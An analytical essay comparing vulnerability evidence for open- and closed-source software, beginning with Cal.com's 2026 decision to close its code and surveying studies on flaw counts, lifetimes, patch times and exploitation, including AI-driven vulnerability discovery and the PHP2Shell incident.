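On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, the scheduling company Cal.com made its production code private, ending five years as an open-source business. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, chief executive Bailey Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason. He argued that breaking into an application once took a skilled attacker with plenty of time, but that AI could now search a published codebase systematically. Cal.com left a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, open under a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

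Pumfleet's main example was inaccurate, and he seems to have combined two separate flaws. He wrote that AI had found a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel" and produced working exploits within hours. The news site It's FOSS pointed out that the flaw was in OpenBSD. Anthropic had described that flaw as a way to crash computers, and the attack its model developed in a few hours used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD.

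His better point was that each AI security scanner reported different vulnerabilities. If so, the scanners had probably found only a small part of the total. In Anderson's model, secrecy helps defenders in that situation because they are unlikely to find the particular flaw an attacker will use.

Discourse, a company that had published the code of its forum software for 13 years, rejected Cal.com's reasoning. Discourse (2026) argued that AI systems can find flaws in compiled programs and running services without the source, and that a web application sends much of its code to users' browsers anyway. In its view, closing the rest would mainly reduce the number of people who could help defend it. Discourse also suspected that companies in Cal.com's position had business motives, such as stopping competitors from copying their work.

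The evidence supports only part of this reply. Cal.com runs a hosted service, so most attackers have no compiled server code to analyse, and in David and Gervais's test, access to the source code doubled the success rate of attacks on running services. Discourse's best example was the 50 security issues fixed in its latest monthly release, but its own team found them with AI, and a closed-source company can scan its code in the same way. Discourse put the full price of one scan at about $2,000, or about $50 through a subscription. However, it argued that publishing its code made it search for flaws earlier and harder, and hundreds of outside developers had contributed security patches over the years.

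Max Corbridge wrote in *Update #47* that his firm, Secure Agentics, was making similar decisions. James Perkins of the infrastructure company Unkey chose to keep its code open. He reasoned that a closed company has to pay for all its own scans and tests, while an open one gets a "shared defense budget" from researchers, curious programmers and competing AI scanners.

This argument is stronger if security depends on spending. On the day of Cal.com's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a British government evaluation of Mythos Preview and cited Drew Breunig's observation that the model's results kept improving as the evaluators spent more on it. Breunig concluded that defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Thousands of companies may depend on the same open-source library, and they can share that cost. In March 2026,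 for example, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others.

Anderson's model gives the amount of outside help a company needs for opening its code to be safer. Suppose that Cal.com's staff search the code for D hours whether or not it is public. If the code is closed, attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λD). If it is open, outsiders increase the total defensive search to nD hours, and attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(nD). Opening the code is therefore safer only if n is greater than λ. This means outsiders must do more than a fifth as much searching as the staff when λ is 1.2, and more than four times as much when λ is 5.

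A popular library that people install on their own computers could easily pass this test, since λ is probably low and many companies have a reason to examine the code. The case for openness is weaker for Cal.com, because λ is higher for a hosted service and few outsiders have much reason to pay for audits of one company's scheduling product. Cal.com's decision is therefore easier to defend than the same decision would be for a library.

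Cal.com may have gained less from hiding its code than its announcement suggests. Pumfleet said that the production code had already diverged significantly from the public version, and that the company had rewritten its authentication and data-handling systems. If it had not published those rewrites, some of its most sensitive code was already private before April. Cal.com also offers large customers a version that runs on their own computers, which gives some outsiders a copy to examine.

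### What the two versions could show

Comparing Cal.com with Cal.diy could provide the study of split code that Anderson had called for, but simply counting the vulnerabilities in each would be misleading. Cal.diy's instructions recommend it only for personal, non-production use, so attackers have less to gain from it and fewer professionals are likely to test it. Cal.com can also fix flaws on its own servers without publishing a CVE entry, which would make the closed version look safer than it is.

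A fairer study would look only at flaws in code that the two versions shared at the time of the split. For each flaw, researchers would need to know who found it and when each version received a fix. If outsiders regularly found flaws in Cal.diy that Cal.com's staff had missed, n would be well above 1. If the staff had usually fixed them already, outside reviewers were adding little.

Testers could also use the shared flaws to estimate λ directly. They could search for them in Cal.diy with the source code and in a private copy of the production service without it, using the same AI agents and budget in both searches. This would require Cal.com's cooperation and would leave out the rewritten authentication and data-handling systems, where a flaw could do the most damage.

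## Open and proprietary products compared by published vulnerabilities

Long before Cal.com divided its code, researchers used public vulnerability records to compare open and closed products that do the same job. Most found small differences or none. But these records depend so heavily on who searches for flaws and who reports them that a real difference could easily go undetected.

### Schryen's comparison of 17 products

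For his 2011 study, Schryen selected widely used products by hand, because most programs have too few published vulnerabilities to analyse or no counterpart with similar functions. His eight open-source and nine closed-source products covered six types of software. He took their vulnerabilities from the NVD as it stood at the end of January 2009 and checked which versions each one affected. Such checks are worthwhile, since *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (2013) found significant errors in the NVD's lists of affected versions of Google's Chrome browser.

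For each product, Schryen calculated the average number of days between published vulnerabilities since its release.

| Type | Open source | Days | Closed source | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2 | 5.2 | Internet Explorer 7 | 13.3 |
| Email | Thunderbird 1 | 13.8 | Outlook Express 6 | 120.7 |
| Web server | Apache 2 | 40.6 | Microsoft IIS 5 | 40.9 |
| Office | OpenOffice 2 | 63.2 | Microsoft Office 2003 | 19.2 |
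| Operating system | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 | 5.5 | Windows 2000 | 9.4 |
| | Debian 3.1 | 6.5 | Windows XP | 9.0 |
| | | | Mac OS X 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Database | MySQL 5 | 46.0 | Oracle 10g | 29.8 |
| | PostgreSQL 8 | 59.0 | IBM DB2 v8 | 136.4 |

Firefox and Thunderbird look much worse than their Microsoft rivals on published vulnerabilities, while OpenOffice looks better than Microsoft Office. Schryen warned against ranking the products' security by these figures, because he had no reliable data on the size of most programs or on how much each attracted people looking for flaws.

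In 12 of the 17 products, published vulnerabilities accumulated at a steady rate. This fits Rescorla's argument that researchers were not using up the supply of flaws, but flaws are not always published soon after they are found. The NVD published the first ten flaws in Oracle's database on a single day, about 200 days after the product's release, and Schryen thought someone had probably found them much earlier.

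Schryen next compared severity scores. The median was 5.7 for open products and 6.8 for closed ones, with a p-value of 0.11. If openness made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. Flaws scoring 7 or more made up about 30% of flaws in the typical open product and 46% in the typical closed one (p = 0.06). Neither result met the usual 5% threshold, so he concluded that the two groups did not differ significantly.

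Seventeen products are too few to show that open and closed source products are equal. The products' median scores average 5.9 for open source and 6.7 for closed source, but they vary widely within each group. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from closed products being 2 points worse to their being half a point better. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 1.8 points.

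The products are also not all independent of one another. Microsoft made six of the nine closed-source products. Red Hat and Debian distribute much of the same code, which probably explains why their severity figures are almost identical.

Schryen then looked for a patch for each vulnerability, allowing an extra four weeks for late ones. The median share left unpatched was 17.6% for open products and 30.4% for closed ones. The closed products varied far more, with a standard deviation of 24.7 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the open ones. Microsoft had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, about 30% in each version of Windows, 48% in its web server and 66% in Internet Explorer 7. The unpatched share for open products ranged from 5% to 26%.

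Microsoft seems to have concentrated on patching the most serious flaws. In Internet Explorer, the median severity was 9.3 for patched flaws and 5.0 for unpatched ones, and Microsoft's other five products showed the same tendency. Apple and Oracle left only 7% and 13% of their flaws unpatched. Schryen concluded that patching depends mainly on each vendor's policy, although open-source development seemed to prevent "extremely bad" behaviour.

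Schryen's data support the first part of this conclusion well. Openness cannot explain why one company patched nearly every flaw in one closed product but only a third of the flaws in another. The second part is less certain. The five products with the worst records were all closed, but they all came from Microsoft, so they are closer to one observation than to five. Schryen also counted a flaw as unpatched if he could find no information about a patch, which would include any flaw that a vendor fixed without announcing it.

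### Patch times for operating systems

Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees (2005) of Purdue University measured how quickly developers released patches in *Software Vulnerabilities*. They collected about 700 flaws in operating systems such as Linux, Windows and Mac OS, most of them from 2001 to 2004, and excluded flaws that affected both open and proprietary systems. They expected open-source developers to patch faster because more people could read the code.

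For the roughly 450 flaws with known dates, open-source developers took an average of 33.8 days from report to patch, and proprietary vendors took 42.4. The researchers then estimated the missing discovery dates of another 170 flaws by drawing random values from a distribution based on the known ones. With these flaws included, the averages were 34.3 and 38.9 days. The paper describes this gap as 14%, but its figures give about 12%.

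Filling in the missing dates cut the gap from 8.6 days to 4.6, so neither number is strong evidence. Open-source developers were slower in 2000, when the sample was small, but faster in each of the next three years. New vulnerabilities appeared at almost the same rate in both groups, one every 4.6 days in open systems and every 4.8 in proprietary ones.

In a longer working paper, *Vulnerabilities and Risk Management of Open Source Software* (2006), Altinkemer, Rees and Sridhar divided the same flaws by severity, type of damage and whether an attacker could exploit them remotely. Open-source developers patched high-severity flaws faster than proprietary vendors did (34 days against 42) but were slower to patch flaws that exposed confidential information (47 days against 36).

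Only these two of the nine comparisons met the researchers' 10% threshold for statistical significance. The researchers used one-sided tests but treated differences in either direction as significant, so each comparison had about a 20% chance of a false positive, and chance alone would produce about two such results in nine. When the study appeared in a journal in 2008, its abstract still described open-source providers as only "marginally quicker".

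The researchers had to collect dates from security mailing lists, databases and vendors' announcements. Google's Project Zero, a team that reports flaws to other companies, has more reliable data on patch times because it records the date of each report itself.

### Counting defects with a scanner

Running the same automated search on open-source and proprietary code avoids the need to rely on published flaws. A static analyser reads source code without running it and flags likely mistakes, such as using memory that the program has already released. The company Coverity scanned open-source projects for free and sold the same tool to commercial developers, then compared the two groups by the number of defects per 1,000 lines of code.

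| Year of the data | Open source | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 2012 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 2013 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 2014 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The 2011 figures come from Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity*, and the 2012 figures from Linux Today's *Analyzing 450 Million Lines of Software Code* (2013). *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), which Synopsys published after buying Coverity, gives the figures for 2013 and 2014. Open source had fewer defects in three of the four years, but year-to-year changes are hard to interpret because the samples changed. For example, the commercial code grew from 700 million lines in the 2013 data to 9.1 billion in the 2014 data.

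Most of these defects are ordinary bugs. When Synopsys counted only defects on the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security flaws in web applications, commercial code looked much better. In Java projects, the scanner flagged 8.61 such defects per 100,000 lines of open-source code and 0.56 in commercial code. The totals were about 1,200 defects in 84 open-source projects and 290 in 86 commercial ones.

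This difference is one of the largest in the debate and favours closed source, but the samples were not representative. The commercial code came from developers already using Coverity's tools, and Synopsys thought they fixed these defects faster because their companies had to comply with security standards. Synopsys also calculated the rates only from projects with at least one such defect. The result therefore describes companies that pay for security tools better than it describes closed source in general.

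A scanner also finds only the kinds of mistakes its makers designed it to detect. It may miss a faulty access rule that lets one customer read another's files, a flaw that can exist even when the code contains no programming error.

Recent studies have much larger samples but often leave out closed software. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), for instance, analysed 31,267 vulnerabilities in 14,675 open-source packages. One reason is that researchers often lack access to closed source code. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, covered only open projects because measuring complexity required the source code.

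### Popular and well-searched products

During the period of the Purdue study, proprietary operating systems had about 95% of the market and open ones less than 3%, but published flaws in both increased at almost the same rate. This could mean that Linux was less secure, since far fewer people had a reason to search it for flaws. Anderson had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar totals for Windows and Linux, because he expected a system with more users to have fewer flaws left.

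*The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) tested whether popular software has more reported vulnerabilities. The study covered 381,993 packages written in the web programming language PHP. All were open source, so a difference in openness could not explain the results. Vulnerabilities had been reported in only 777 packages, or 0.2%. Compared with the rest, these averaged more installations, more dependent programs and more followers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

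The six measures of popularity and the number of releases together accounted for less than 5% of the variation in reported flaws. The evidence on popularity also conflicts, since a 2018 study of Java packages by Siavvas and colleagues concluded that it was not a reliable indicator of security. Ruohonen and Ramadan could not tell whether popular packages contained more flaws or only received more attention. But they doubted that the other 381,216 packages were free of flaws, and suggested that developers were more likely to review popular code.

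An example shows how a product can look less secure because researchers searched it more thoroughly. Suppose two programs each have a million lines of code. Program A, which is open source, has 100 vulnerabilities, and program B, which is closed source, has 200. In one year, researchers find 60% of the flaws in A but only 10% of those in B. Both makers fix all the flaws found, but B's maker publishes only the eight most severe.

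| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities at the start | 100 | 200 |
| Found and fixed | 60 | 20 |
| Published | 60 | 8 |
| Remaining | 40 | 180 |

B started with twice as many flaws as A and now has four and a half times as many, but the published totals would make A look more than seven times worse. B's published flaws would also have a higher median severity, only because its maker left out the minor ones. Such omissions could explain some of the severity gap Schryen found between open and closed products.

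Following the programs for longer would help in this example. If researchers kept finding the same share of each program's remaining flaws and nobody added new code, they would find 24 flaws in A and 18 in B in the second year, then about 10 in A and 16 in B in the third. But real programs keep gaining code, and the steady totals in most of Schryen's products suggest that such a reversal may take many years or never happen.

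Differences in size also make vulnerability counts hard to compare. The Linux kernel has more than 41 million lines of code, much of it for hardware that most users do not own. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* says that many of the kernel's CVE entries are therefore irrelevant to any particular system. Dividing the number of vulnerabilities by the number of lines would correct for size but not for relevance, and outsiders usually cannot count the lines in a closed product.

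### Different rules for issuing CVE numbers

Vendors also disagree about which flaws deserve a CVE number. According to *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, some do not bother to register theirs, and others tend to register only severe ones.

The Linux kernel team took the opposite approach when it gained control of its own CVE numbering in February 2024. In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, team member Lee Jones (2024) explained that three people reviewed every change to the first kernel version they covered. A change received a number immediately if all three thought it fixed a possible security problem, and the team discussed changes with two votes. In its first four months, the team issued 863 numbers for 16,514 changes, or about 5%.

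The team does not try to exclude minor flaws. Jones argued that people use the kernel in so many ways that nobody can judge how serious a flaw is for all of them, and that an attacker can combine several apparently harmless flaws. Under the old system, many companies that distributed Linux installed only the fixes with CVE numbers and so missed hundreds of other security fixes. According to heise's *Linux*, critics, including some kernel developers, replied that many of the new entries did not describe real vulnerabilities.

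The change took Linux from issuing no CVE numbers to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*. It also altered the record of earlier years. More than 4,200 of the team's first 9,746 valid numbers went to flaws that developers had fixed before 2024, according to figures that the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman posted as gregkh. Researchers counting Linux flaws from 2022 could therefore get very different totals from data downloaded in 2023 and data downloaded in 2026.

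In a separate post, as gregkh, Kroah-Hartman also counted entries by vendor for the first half of 2026. Linux had 2,308, Google 1,752, Microsoft 843 and Apple 284. He complained that other vendors submitted only the flaws they felt like reporting, and he did not take the counts as evidence that Linux was the least secure. The comparison is also between a single kernel and every product that Microsoft or Apple makes.

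A change of rules can explain the jump in 2024, but a second jump in 2026 more likely came from better searching. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) reports that each kernel version had typically fixed about 500 numbered flaws, while version 7.2 fixed about 1,500. AI tools were searching code that people rarely reviewed, and most of the new flaws were low-priority and in old, little-used drivers, the code that controls particular hardware.

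Mozilla, which develops Firefox, has stricter criteria for assigning CVE numbers and often combines many flaws under one number. In April 2026, it announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The release had just over 40 CVE entries, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that only three of them credited Claude. SecurityWeek inferred that many of the other flaws were minor or did not qualify for a number.

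Grouping several flaws into one entry may explain much of the difference. OpenNET (2026) reported 255 entries for Firefox in the first half of the year, including one that covered 155 flaws and another that covered 110. Counting those flaws separately would raise the total to 518.

Attacks also do not necessarily rise as fast as the number of published vulnerabilities. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the number of CVE entries grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number of flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities grew by only 10%.

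## How long flaws survive, how fast they are fixed and when they are attacked

A count of vulnerabilities gives a flaw that lasted ten years the same weight as one that developers removed within a week. Researchers have therefore also measured how long flaws stay in the code, how quickly software makers fix them once they are reported, and how soon attackers exploit them.

### How long flaws stay in the code

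In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues estimated vulnerability lifetimes in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. They chose projects with at least 100 CVE entries and matched 5,914 entries to the changes that fixed them.

The date of a fix is easy to find, but the date when the flaw entered the code usually is not. Version-control software such as Git records when someone last changed each line. The researchers looked up these dates for the lines that a fix removed and the lines around any code it added. They then averaged the dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines. For example, if two of the lines date from 2014 and one from 2017, the method dates the flaw to 2015.

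The method is often wrong for a single flaw, because someone may have edited a line for an unrelated reason. The researchers tested it on 1,171 flaws whose origins other people had already traced. Its estimates were 117 days too long on average, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days. Many of the errors cancel out in a larger sample, so the margin of error for an average falls from about 395 days with 20 flaws to about 176 days with 100.

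| Project | What it does | Flaws matched to a fix | Average lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser | 1,580 | 2.1 |
| FFmpeg | Video and audio processing | 277 | 3.0 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,498 | 3.7 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 1,473 | 4.7 |
| QEMU | Computer emulation | 213 | 4.8 |
| Wireshark | Network analysis | 314 | 5.0 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 132 | 5.2 |
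| PostgreSQL | Database | 76 | 6.4 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption | 144 | 7.1 |
| PHP | Programming language | 281 | 7.9 |
| tcpdump | Network analysis | 115 | 8.7 |

The average across all flaws was 1,501 days, or about four years. Most of the data came from Chromium, Firefox and Linux, and giving each project equal weight raises the average to 5.3 years.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that old flaws disappear at about the same rate as new ones. The average lifetime is 1,501 days, so developers fix about 22% of the remaining flaws each year and half of them in a little under three years. Within a project, the researchers found no evidence that some types of flaw lasted longer than others. This fits Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order, although the data leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

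Alexopoulos and colleagues warned against ranking projects by these lifetimes. A flaw cannot be older than the code that contains it, and average lifetimes closely tracked the average age of a project's code. The long lifetimes in tcpdump may therefore reflect old code as much as a weak search for flaws. They suggested comparing the age of vulnerable code with the age of all the code. In the four projects where they did this, the vulnerable code was younger, and in Chromium the gap was growing. They took this as a sign that developers might eventually remove most flaws from the oldest code.

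The average lifetime of flaws grew by about 43 days a year. The researchers thought the more likely explanation was that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them. Lifetimes could also have grown because developers were adding fewer new flaws and catching up on old ones, but then young flaws should have made up a shrinking share of those fixed. Instead, the distribution of lifetimes kept its exponential shape.

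A better search can also make average lifetimes look longer, because it finds old flaws that earlier searches missed. Fuzzers became common in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to raise average lifetimes at first and then reduce them, but saw neither effect in Linux. AI searches may now be raising the average by finding old flaws. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

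### Why a short lifetime can go with many flaws

Ozment and Schechter traced the flaws found in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2005. Li and Paxson report in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* that these flaws had a median lifetime of more than 2.6 years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 onwards. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox.

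Shi and colleagues compared Firefox and OpenBSD at the same age, using the first nine years of each program in their data. Vulnerabilities lasted 549 days on average in Firefox and 1,227 days in OpenBSD. But for most of those nine years, Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD.

These results are compatible because the number of flaws in a program depends on how fast developers add them as well as how long they last. Suppose developers add ten flaws a year to program A, and these last four years on average. A then contains about 40 flaws at any time. If developers add 200 flaws a year to program B, and these last one year on average, B contains about 200 flaws, five times as many as A, even though its flaws have a much shorter average lifetime.

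Firefox also had more developers than OpenBSD and released several test versions before each final one, which probably helped people find its flaws sooner. It had far more users, so more researchers had a reason to search it. Part of the gap in density arises because Shi and colleagues counted an OpenBSD patch that fixed several flaws as one vulnerability, but counted Firefox flaws separately even when they shared a CVE number.

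Both programs had fewer known vulnerabilities per line as they aged, but the number per line of newly added code rose and fell without clearly improving. This suggests that the gains came mostly from repairing old code, although researchers have had less time to find flaws in recent versions.

Flaw lifetimes from different studies are hard to compare. For Firefox, Shi and colleagues found an average of 549 days, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found 1,339. Shi's team dated each flaw by the most recent of the lines that its fix changed, and treated all flaws from before March 2011 as first appearing in that month's release. Both choices shorten the estimate.

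Comparable figures for closed software hardly exist, because its makers rarely publish a history of changes. Outsiders could test old releases to find the first one that contained a known flaw, but this would take much more work.

*Familiarity breeds contempt* (2010) covered both open and closed products by using dates that are easier to obtain, measuring the time from a version's release to the disclosure of its first four vulnerabilities. Factors outside the software influenced the rate of discovery much more than the software's own properties did. Even in a good set of data on closed products, flaw lifetimes might therefore depend more on who was searching than on the code.

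### How fast makers fix reported flaws

Most of a flaw's lifetime passes before anyone reports it. The average flaw in Alexopoulos and colleagues' Linux data lasted 1,733 days, but Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix flaws that Google's Project Zero reported. The repair period still matters because at least one outsider already knows about the flaw.

Project Zero gives a software maker 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details of a flaw, plus 14 more if the maker promises to finish by then. Ryan Schoen, a member of the team, analysed the 376 flaws it reported under this rule from 2019 to 2021. Makers had fixed 351 of them. The averages below cover only fixed flaws.

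| Maker | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 90% |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 79% |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 80% |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% |

Linux developers fixed flaws fastest and companies best known for closed software were among the slowest, but the makers also differ in how they deliver fixes. Apple and Microsoft send updates directly to most of their users. Linux kernel developers publish corrected source code, which phone makers and companies such as Red Hat must then include in their own products. Android uses the Linux kernel, but flaws in Android phones were not fixed faster than flaws in iPhones. The average was 72 days for Google's and Samsung's Android phones and 70 for Apple's iPhones, although the two Android samples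 contained only 16 flaws in total.

Release schedules seem to explain much of the delay. Schoen suspected that Microsoft's average was slow partly because it normally issues security updates once a month. He could examine the effect of release schedules more closely in three browsers with open-source code, because their developers' changes are public.

| Browser | Flaws | Days from report to public fix in the code | Days from public fix to release | Total |
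|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

WebKit is the open-source core of Apple's Safari. Its developers wrote fixes faster than Firefox's developers did, but Apple took two months to deliver them to users. WebKit users waited more than twice as long as Chrome users, and openness cannot explain the difference because the code of both was public.

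Schoen cautioned that software makers may respond faster to Project Zero than to others who report flaws, because they trust its reports and know that it will publish the details. The overall average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, though the team's choice of targets also changed from year to year.

Li and Paxson studied a much wider range of open-source software, covering 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. Most of these projects had only one vulnerability in the data, so the sample includes many small projects that the lifetime studies left out. Developers had no patch ready for 21.2% of the vulnerabilities when they became public, and more than a quarter of those still had none 30 days later. Li and Paxson cite an older study in which about 30% of Windows vulnerabilities had no patch at disclosure. This comparison favours open source, as did Schryen's figures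 for unpatched vulnerabilities, but Li and Paxson's study and the older one covered different periods and used different methods.

A fast fix is also of little use if it does not work. Li and Paxson manually checked 50 cases and estimated that about 7% of security fixes left part of the vulnerability in place and about 5% introduced a new error. Developers typically took another six months to complete an incomplete fix. No similar estimate exists for closed products.

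Newer figures suggest that fixing bugs has not kept up with finding them. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,946 Linux kernel bugs that Google's automated testing system, syzbot, had found and developers had fixed. The median time to fix was 35 days, but the mean was 138, and 13% of the bugs took more than a year. About half the delay came before anyone proposed a patch. The median has stayed at about three weeks since 2019, even though bug-finding tools have improved.

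These bugs are not directly comparable to Project Zero's reports, because many are not vulnerabilities and more than a quarter came without a way to reproduce the problem, which makes them harder to fix. But carefully chosen flaws can also overwhelm maintainers. Bai and colleagues note that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. As of the figures they cite, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them.

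### Attacks on disclosed flaws

HITBSecNews' *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010) reports that Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied what attackers did after a vulnerability became known. He took two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack, and matched the 400 million alerts with information about the targeted software.

LinuxInsider reported that attackers were more likely to exploit a vulnerability if the software was open source. The attacks also began to spread sooner, reached more targets and were more numerous. Ransbotham's explanation, in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, was that before a release, many readers may find flaws that the developers missed, but once a flaw is public, attackers can read the same code to learn how the flaw works and how best to exploit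 it.

This is some of the most direct evidence that openness helps attackers, but it concerns the risk from each disclosed flaw, not from the whole program. If an open program had half as many disclosed flaws as a closed one, and each was 50% more likely to attract an attack, attackers would exploit a quarter fewer flaws in the open program. Ransbotham did not conclude that open source was less secure. Xakep (2010) reported that he thought open-source developers might catch more vulnerabilities before release, and that the flaws in the two groups might differ in importance.

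The alerts are also an imperfect measure of attacks. They record attempts, most of which may fail, and a detection system usually recognises only attacks for which someone has written a rule. If the rules cover open-source flaws better, attacks on those flaws will appear more common. In the mailing-list post *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, dave (2010) objected that the data did not justify Ransbotham's conclusions and that a better analysis would probably contradict them.

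Exploitation rates also vary widely among open-source projects. The security firm RiskSense examined 2,694 vulnerabilities in 54 major open-source projects and found that 89, or 3.3%, had been turned into working attacks, according to Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often*. In the most heavily targeted projects, the share was at least 10%.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities in both open and closed products that attackers are known to have used. Popular products attract more attacks, so counting the entries by maker would not show which kind of software is safer. An open-source library may also be part of many commercial products, so it is not always clear whether an attack should count against open or closed software.

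### How a fix can reveal the flaw

*A Theory of Open Source Security* (Lin and Li, 2023) cites a 2005 study by Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang that found a spike in attacks after patches were released. This suggests that attackers were targeting users who had not yet installed the patches.

With closed software, attackers normally have to wait for the new version before they can compare it with the old one. In an open project, they can start as soon as a developer adds the fix to the public code. They can work out the flaw from the lines that changed and write an attack while users are still waiting for a release. That wait can last for weeks, as the browser figures show.

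In Li and Paxson's data, developers had added a fix to the public code before the vulnerability was disclosed in nearly 70% of cases, and more than a week before in over half. The median security fix changed seven lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, so an attacker who found one would have little to read.

Finding the security fixes among other changes was harder. Li and Paxson tried to train software to identify them from developers' descriptions, but it was not accurate enough. In one sample, only about 6% of bug fixes concerned security. AI agents can probably do better by reading the code itself, since the best agent in the *CyberBinGym* test identified most patched flaws even without the source code.

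An open project can reduce this risk without closing its code. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes to shorten the time between publishing the change and releasing the new version, but this means fewer people can check the fix before it reaches users.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities known as PHP2Shell. PHP is open source and runs on an estimated 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a web server without logging in. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

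The flaws affected PHP versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Version 5.4.0 came out in 2012, so at least one flaw had probably been in the code for about 14 years. That is almost twice the average lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for flaws in PHP.

Information about the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice people shared in the meantime. The developer Vincent Schmalbach used PHP's source code to check two temporary protections, including blocking a type of file upload. This was a small example of outsiders using open code for defence. However, Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, warned that only an update would solve the problem.

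Several organisations run decoy servers that record what attackers try, and their data give a rough timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive their first suspicious request |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fixes |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq records the first attempt using a second method |

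The attempt on 17 October suggests that someone knew about the flaws at least four days before users could install a fix. The second method appeared on OffSeq's decoys a little over two hours after the scheduled release. Attackers may have learned it from the published fix or from the leak. OffSeq saw requests from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, and its decoys could not be exploited.

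Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could update. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) described a worldwide rush to install the fixes, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks does not settle this, because the rapid updates and temporary access limits may have prevented them.

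On 17 July 2026, the security company Searchlight Cyber disclosed a way to take over sites that use WordPress, which is open source. Tools for testing the attack appeared online within hours, and attackers immediately began scanning for vulnerable sites, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026).

Attackers can also start on a flaw in closed-source software before it is disclosed. MacDonald (2026) recorded in *Field Notes* that in April, attackers quietly probed a flaw in cPanel, a proprietary program for managing web servers, for 17 days before its maker disclosed it.

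## Whether more contributors and reviewers mean fewer vulnerabilities

Raymond's line about eyeballs is the informal version of a longer claim in *Release Early, Release Often*: "Given a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base ..." Beta-testers use a program before its final release and report what goes wrong, so Raymond did not mean only people who read code. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) made this point and added that the wording does not limit the claim to open source.

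Raymond named the claim after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who in about 1991 sometimes released more than one new kernel in a day. Raymond thought these frequent releases worked because each tester uses a program differently and knows different things, so a bug that puzzles its author may be obvious to someone else. Testers have to communicate with a coordinating developer but hardly at all with one another, so a project can add testers with little extra coordination. Torvalds corrected one detail, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

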